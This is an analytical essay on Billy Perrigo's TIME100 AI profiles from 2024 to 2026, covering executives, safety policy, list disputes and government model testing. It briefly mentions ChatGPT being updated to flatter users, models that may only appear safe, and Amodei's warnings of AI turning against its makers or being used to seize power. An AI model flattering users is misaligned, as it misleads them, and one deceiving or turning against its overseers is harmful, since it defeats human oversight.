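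Perrigo calls this a breakthrough that might make AI less dangerous. Olah was more careful, and said that with a lot more progress researchers might be able to tell whether models are safe or "just appear safe". The profile omits a caution from TIME's May report that researchers had found nowhere near all of the model's features. This matters because a dangerous tendency could lie in the features they hadn't found. Researchers have since traced how models reach some of their answers and used interpretability to examine new models before release, but they still can't use it to certify that a model is safe.

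### The heads of the companies

Perrigo comes closest to testing an executive's argument about safety in his profile of Dario Amodei. As a young researcher, Amodei helped establish the scaling laws, the finding that neural networks reliably improve with more data and computing power. He fears people could lose control of advanced AI, and that before then someone could use it to make biological or chemical weapons. He believes researchers can solve these problems only by building and studying the most powerful models.

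In TIME's *Dario Amodei* (2024), Perrigo writes, "That argument may be true, but it's also good for business." Anthropic expected almost $850 million in revenue that year, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by some measures the most powerful public model when it came out. Perrigo also credits Anthropic with the first responsible scaling policy. The profile is more searching than the 2023 one of Amodei and his sister, although Perrigo doesn't say what evidence would persuade Amodei to stop building.

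The profiles of Altman, Satya Nadella, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang are not interviews, so Perrigo could raise the safety researchers' worries only in his own narration. He does so at length only with Altman. *Sam Altman* covers the resignations and Leike's accusation that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Perrigo also reports Altman's private stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, and the restrictive agreements that led whistleblowers to approach the US financial regulator. In OpenAI's defence, he mentions a new safety committee and a statement from Taylor that Altman had disclosed his investments to the board. He doesn't return to the promise of 20% of computing power, which was the easiest promise to check. TIME discloses at the end that it has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, but the deal doesn't seem to have softened the profile.

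In *Satya Nadella*, Perrigo (2024) presents part of the same story as shrewd business. Microsoft's chief executive offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, "essentially neutralizing the board's threat". In the Toner profile, pressure from Microsoft and others helps explain why self-regulation failed. Perrigo never asks whether a large investor should have been able to undo a nonprofit board's decision.

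In *Mark Zuckerberg*, Perrigo (2024) explains why Meta published the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained network, for others to build on. The policy put pressure on rivals that sell access to their models and helped Meta recruit researchers. Perrigo notes that some open-source advocates found Meta's licences too restrictive. He does not mention misuse, though he had raised that worry with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face a year earlier. TIME's *Jensen Huang* covers the Nvidia chief's celebrity and how chips designed for video games turned out to suit neural networks, and it does not mention risk either.

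Only Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, answered questions for his profile. Jacobs may have taken part in the interview, because in his letter he quotes one of the answers as something Pichai "told me". Most of the 11 questions in TIME's *Sundar Pichai* are about Google's business and its effects on publishers and artists. Several are tough, including one on a court ruling that Google had an illegal monopoly in search.

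Pichai said that the AI summaries in Google's search results produced false statements at a rate of, "let's say, one in 10 million". The published interview includes no follow-up, though months earlier the summaries had become notorious for advising people to put glue on pizza. The only question about Project Astra, a Google assistant that responds to voice and video, is what it costs to run. That was an opportunity to bring up Gabriel's paper on assistants, which also came from Google.

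The last question, which comes closest to long-term risk, is about an alleged argument between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk over whether it would be good for digital life to outcompete human life. Asked if he agreed with Page, Pichai said that he and the founders hadn't discussed it in those terms, and that they were more likely to talk about why cancer detection wasn't improving faster.

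Perrigo also profiled three founders of smaller companies. Jonathan Ross began Google's AI chip as a side project before founding the chipmaker Groq, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jonathan Ross*. Victor Riparbelli's company, Synthesia, lets businesses make videos without cameras or studios, according to the World Economic Forum's *Victor Riparbelli*. Aravind Srinivas runs Perplexity, an AI search engine.

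### The dispute over Musk and Johansson

Most of the public argument about the 2024 list concerned TIME's decisions to leave out Musk and to include the actor Scarlett Johansson, whom it also put on the cover. Perrigo is not known to have profiled either of them that year. The New York Post (2024) called Musk's omission "head-scratching" and quoted social media users who accused TIME of bias and a "personal vendetta".

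The critics had a reasonable case. Musk had founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and released the chatbot Grok. Tesla was developing self-driving cars, and his company Neuralink had put a brain implant in a paralysed patient. The Express Tribune (2024) contrasted this record with that of Johansson, who had no formal role in AI development. Musk's competitors, the heads of Google, Microsoft and Meta, were all on the list.

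TweakTown's *TIME's most 100 influential people in AI list doesn't include Elon Musk* attributed Musk's omission to his support for Donald Trump. It also complained that Altman and Zuckerberg were missing, but both were on the list, with profiles by Perrigo. The writer probably mistook the cover for the whole list, since the cover credits in TIME (2024) name 18 people and neither man is among them. The political explanation is also hard to reconcile with Musk's inclusion in 2023 and again in 2025, after he had worked in Trump's administration.

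Turnover is the more likely explanation for Musk's absence. The editors were looking for new people and added 91, so they must have dropped about as many from the 2023 list, including Musk. Critics contrasted him with Pichai, Nadella and Zuckerberg, who were apparently new to the list.

But TIME had no rule against repeats. It named Altman, Amodei, Huang, Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman as people who were on the list for a second time, and Sutskever was a seventh. The editors evidently made exceptions for people they thought too important to drop, and decided Musk was not one of them. That was defensible in the summer of 2024, when xAI was a year old and still catching up with the leading labs. Musk announced only days before the list appeared that Colossus, the giant computing cluster critics cited in his favour, was running. Even so, he had a stronger claim to an exception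 than Suleyman, who had recently become head of Microsoft's consumer AI business under Nadella.

Johansson's inclusion is easier to defend. In May 2024 she said OpenAI had given ChatGPT a voice very like hers after she refused to provide her own. OpenAI denied imitating her but withdrew the voice, so her complaint changed a leading company's product. Heidi Luo, a reporter at BTW Media, saw her selection as a sign of the entertainment industry's growing concern about misuse of AI. But her selection stretches the word "influential" to cover a single dispute, however important it was for performers.

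TIME doesn't appear to have answered the complaints about Musk. The New York Post and The Express Tribune both quote Jacobs's remark about AI moving "out of the lab and into the world", but he wrote it before the dispute began, in the letter that accompanied the list. The Express Tribune also reports that TIME had labelled companies on the list that Salesforce's investment arm had a stake in, but that addresses a separate complaint about Marc Benioff's ownership of the magazine.

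## The 2025 and 2026 lists: company power, infrastructure and government testing

Elon Musk returned to the list in August 2025, a year after the argument over his absence. Harry Booth wrote his profile. Jacobs focused his letter that year on another contest among rich companies, the one to hire researchers. In the print issue of TIME, he compared the hiring to the market for basketball stars. Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly made nine-figure offers, and two of his recruits, Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman, were on the list.

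Jacobs also wrote that investment in computer-processing equipment was growing nearly four times as fast as GDP, and that it was too soon to tell whether this was for better or worse. Stuart Russell, who was on the list again, estimated that planned spending could be 25 times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. The project cost about $30 billion in today's money, so his estimate is roughly $750 billion.

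Jacobs named Pope Leo XIV, Yoshua Bengio and the French minister Clara Chappaz among the people on the list who were warning about AI. Perrigo is not known to have profiled any of them, and Tharin Pillay wrote the profile of Russell. In the same issue, Perrigo reported from Paris on the risks of a race between American and Chinese companies to build artificial general intelligence, in a separate feature called *Getting There First*.

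### Altman and Amodei on speed

Perrigo's five known profiles from 2025 are all of company executives. Two of these executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had explained their views on risk in essays and interviews that year, and the remarks here come from those.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected people to adapt to very capable AI much as they had adapted to earlier technologies. He proposed solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controlled too much of it. The essay doesn't cover what a company should do if alignment takes longer than building the system.

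Altman's position on regulation had changed more than his optimism had. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

Amodei also expected very powerful AI within a few years, but he was gloomier about the consequences. He told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In an essay on interpretability that April, he wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Anthropic is one of the companies developing the technology, however, so whether it continues is partly his decision. He wanted researchers to be able to detect most problems inside a model by 2027, but he also thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his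 own estimates, the inspection tools might come too late.

Perrigo's other Anthropic subject that year was Mike Krieger, the chief product officer, who had co-founded Instagram. Krieger's job was to turn research into products. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. A year earlier, Perrigo had profiled two of the company's researchers, Amanda Askell and Chris Olah.

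TIME also ran a longer piece on Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, whose work resembled Askell's. That spring OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. TIME announced the piece in a press release without naming the writer, so it can't be attributed to Perrigo.

### Prince and Blania on a web full of machines

Matthew Prince and Alex Blania were both selling ways to deal with the growing share of internet activity that comes from software. Prince runs Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack and handles about a fifth of web traffic. On 1 July 2025 the company began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. These programs copy web pages to train AI models or answer questions. Cloudflare also started testing a system that lets websites set a price for each page a crawler copies.

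Prince bases his case on how many pages a company copies from a site for each visitor it sends back to the site. He told Axios in June 2025 that Google had copied two pages per visitor ten years earlier and now copied 18. The figure was 1,500 for OpenAI and 60,000 for Anthropic. A publisher that relies on advertising or subscriptions earns nothing from a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot and never visits the site.

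The figures come from Cloudflare, which hopes to profit from the fix. The fix is also incomplete, because Google used the same crawler for its search index and its AI search summaries. A site that blocked that crawler would disappear from Google Search. TIME is not neutral either, as a publisher that needs visitors and has a licensing deal with OpenAI.

Blania's company, Tools for Humanity, works on proof of personhood, a way for someone to show a website that they are a real and unique human without giving their name. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises and turns the image into a code. If nobody has registered that code before, the person gets a digital ID. Blania argues that AI agents will soon imitate people well enough to pass older checks, such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of photographs.

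Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity and is its chairman, so he has a stake both in the agents and in the product that tells people apart from them. Regulators in Spain, Hong Kong and elsewhere ordered the company to stop collecting iris data. Even with better privacy, the ID can show that a person registered, but that person could still hand the account to an agent. Perrigo had written TIME's cover story on the Orb earlier that year.

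### The frame for 2026

Jacobs (2026), in *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*, introduced "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders". He also called the field "explosive and divisive", according to The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026). His examples were Musk taking an AI company public, Amodei clashing with the Pentagon, Larry Ellison of Oracle racing to build data centres, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, whose Chinese models sometimes beat advanced American ones.

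Jacobs also described a growing coalition of politicians and advocates who warn about AI. The State of AI reports that he named Senator Bernie Sanders, the union leader Liz Shuler and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Sanders told TIME, "I think we have to stop the development of superintelligence," which goes well beyond anything proposed by the people Perrigo profiled that year.

The 2024 list already included critics backed by institutions: a California state senator, Scott Wiener, and two officers of a content moderators' union. The State of AI therefore overstated the change when it argued that such critics were new to the list. But Sanders and Shuler are far better known than those three, and Shuler leads the largest federation of unions in the United States.

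### Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei is the only person Perrigo is known to have profiled for all four lists. In 2026, as in 2023, he shared the entry with his sister Daniela. By then, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

In February 2026 Perrigo reported in TIME that Anthropic had also dropped the central pledge of its responsible scaling policy, which was not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told him that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In 2023 Dario Amodei had hoped that Anthropic's example would make other companies more cautious, but in this case competition led Anthropic to loosen its own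 policy.

Amodei was still warning about AI. In an essay that January, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be only a year or two away. He discussed biological weapons, AI systems that turn against their makers, and the use of AI to seize power, and he included AI companies among those who might seize it.

Perrigo covered a third Anthropic co-founder in TIME's *Jack Clark* (2026). In early March Clark gave up responsibility for policy to run the Anthropic Institute, a new arm of the company meant to share "information that only Anthropic knows" and help the world prepare for the shocks its staff expect. He soon said that recursive self-improvement, which Perrigo describes as a runaway form of AI development that speeds up without human involvement, could be two years away. Clark told Perrigo he wanted policymakers to see the evidence early enough to consider unusual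 measures.

"It's our duty to be honest about what we see," Clark said. But outsiders can't easily check information that only Anthropic has, and Anthropic chooses what to release. Perrigo includes no outside expert on the forecast and doesn't ask whether Anthropic would stop if it saw the runaway process begin. His 2024 profile of Amodei was sharper because he pointed out that the company's safety argument was also good for business.

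### Musk at SpaceX

Musk had merged xAI with SpaceX by the time Perrigo profiled him. He took the combined company public in June 2026 at a value of $1.7 trillion, in the largest public offering in history. SpaceX then announced plans to buy Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, was on the same list as Musk.

Perrigo (2026), in *Elon Musk*, contrasts these deals with a poor safety record. People had used the company's chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of women and children without consent, and stronger safeguards came two weeks after this emerged. In the latest safety rankings from the Future of Life Institute, xAI fell to seventh of nine developers, none of which scored above C+. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and signed its 2023 pause letter, so the low grade can't be attributed to hostility. Perrigo doesn't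 mention Musk's ties to the institute. SpaceX did not respond to his request for comment.

Perrigo recalls that when Musk invested in DeepMind and co-founded OpenAI, he said he did so because he feared AI might threaten human existence. "Today, his view is less clear," Perrigo writes. He quotes Musk as saying at a 2025 product launch that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

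That remark was a year old, so it is weak evidence of what Musk believed in August 2026. But it fits what he did. He founded xAI in the same year he signed the pause letter, and has been trying to catch up with the leading labs ever since.

The profile ends with a disclosure that Marc Benioff, TIME's co-owner, has invested in SpaceX. The Clark profile has a similar note about Salesforce's stake in Anthropic.

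### Arvind Raman and the government's testing centre

Arvind Raman was new to AI oversight when TIME put him among the Leaders. He directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that sets technical standards. The Senate confirmed him on 18 May 2026, and he took the oath on 30 June (ANSI, *Movers and Shakers*, 2026). In July he also became acting head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where his predecessor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Raman had held the post for about a month when the list came out, so his place on it reflects the importance of the office more than his work there.

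CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. When the Trump administration renamed it, NIST (2025) described its new role as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. By March 2026 its focus areas, as listed by NIST (2026), were:

- the spread of AI through the US economy
- the adoption of American AI abroad
- competition with China
- the secure deployment of American AI
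- the protection of American AI from adversaries

The list does not include loss of human control over AI, one of the worries that led governments to set up safety institutes in 2023.

In TIME's *Arvind Raman* (2026), Perrigo writes that the centre develops and runs tests that measure what the most advanced models can do and how dangerous they are. It shares what it learns with other parts of government, while the more secretive national security agencies do some testing of their own. Under a framework that the White House completed in early August, the government asks companies to hand over models before release, but they can refuse. The White House did not publish the framework's details.

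"We are not regulatory by any means," Raman told Perrigo. "Our purpose is to help the industry." Perrigo also describes the administration's growing concern about models with dangerous hacking abilities. He doesn't spell out the tension between the two, which is that a centre meant to help companies move faster has little reason to tell one of them to wait.

Raman was accurate about CAISI, but the profile could leave readers thinking that the government had no hold over the labs. The Commerce Department had already used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not let them return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the combination of voluntary testing and export controls amounts to licensing in practice. A company that has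 watched this happen to a rival may not feel free to turn down a voluntary test. Perrigo had asked Ian Hogarth in 2023 what access Britain's taskforce had secured, but the profile of Raman does not include the equivalent question of what happens to a lab that refuses.

### Chips, data centres and investors

Most of Perrigo's other 2026 subjects supply what the labs need to train and run their models. Ellison's Oracle has a contract, reportedly worth $300 billion, to provide OpenAI with computing power. Josh Payne's Nscale builds data centres, including one in Arctic Norway. Andrew Feldman's Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate that competes with Nvidia's. Ali Ghodsi runs Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, is co-chief executive of Prometheus, a start-up that applies AI to engineering and manufacturing.

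Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie are both researchers and owners. At Google they developed a method for using AI to lay out computer chips, and their company, Ricursive Intelligence, aims to automate much more of chip design. If it works, better chips will train better AI, which will design better chips. Investors are funding efforts to speed up this hardware version of the loop that Clark warned about.

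Pat Grady and Alfred Lin lead the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, which has backed Ricursive as well as OpenAI, xAI and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to stay out of the AI race. Sequoia can profit whichever of these labs wins.

### Did Perrigo's subjects change?

Six of Perrigo's 14 known profiles in 2024 were of people closely associated with AI safety or ethics: Sutskever, Helen Toner, Iason Gabriel, Askell, Olah and Dario Amodei. In 2026 only three of his 11 known profiles, those of the Amodeis, Clark and Raman, have much to do with safety. These counts could suggest that he moved from safety researchers to the owners of capital and computing power.

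Much of that difference comes from the missing Thinkers bylines, since five of the six people in 2024 were Thinkers. A count limited to Leaders and Innovators would leave out Clark, who is neither, and may leave out other safety profiles too. But the unknown entries aren't all about safety people. TIME's *Mira Murati* (2026), for example, covers a former OpenAI executive who now runs her own AI company.

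The Leaders and Innovators categories can be compared directly across the years. In 2024, Perrigo's profiles in them already covered owners of computing power, including the heads of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. In 2026 he wrote more about companies further down the supply chain. Four of his nine profiles in those categories were of people who build data centres or make or design chips, compared with two of eight in 2024 and none of five in 2025.

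The editors' choices changed less than Perrigo's subjects did. TIME's 2025 Leaders already included the heads of Nvidia, Qualcomm, TSMC, Huawei and Arm, all profiled by other writers. So part of the apparent shift is that Perrigo wrote more profiles of such executives in 2026. The evidence supports a growing interest in infrastructure, but it doesn't show that he stopped writing about safety.

### The complaints about 2026

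Gizmodo's *Guess Who Didn’t Make TIME’s Top 100 People in AI List?* objected most to the absence of Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $96.2 billion, and most of the industry depends on its chips. Gizmodo also noted that Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis were missing, while Ben Affleck and Paris Hilton were on the list. It accused TIME of favouring pop culture icons over the companies that supply the AI boom.

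The list doesn't support the wider accusation. TIME's 2026 page lists the heads of Broadcom, Micron, Cerebras, CoreWeave and Amazon Web Services, as well as Ellison and Payne. Affleck had founded a company that makes AI tools for film-makers, which Netflix bought for a reported $587 million. Hassabis's absence is easier to explain than Huang's, because Gizmodo itself says Hassabis recently left his post as DeepMind's chief executive.

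Gizmodo quotes a statement from Jacobs explaining TIME's choices. He wrote that Ayesha Javed had worked for months with journalists and contributors to find people "who best represent the year's key storylines" and who were, in TIME's opinion, doing most to drive them. Under that test, Huang could lose his place because his importance was no longer news. TIME had also just honoured him, Zuckerberg and Hassabis in December 2025, when it named "the architects of AI" its Person of the Year. But in the list's title, TIME calls its choices the most influential people, and by that measure leaving out Huang is hard to defend, especially as Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei all kept their places.

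The balance of the list is also open to criticism. Only 11 of the 51 Leaders and Innovators in 2026 are women, about the same share as in 2025. More than half of the entries in those two categories went to people at American or Canadian organizations, though the number of people from Chinese companies rose from four in 2025 to nine in 2026, counting Xiao Hong of Manus. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech is the only one of the 51 whom TIME lists by an academic post, but TIME puts most researchers among the Thinkers, so this is weak evidence about the whole list.
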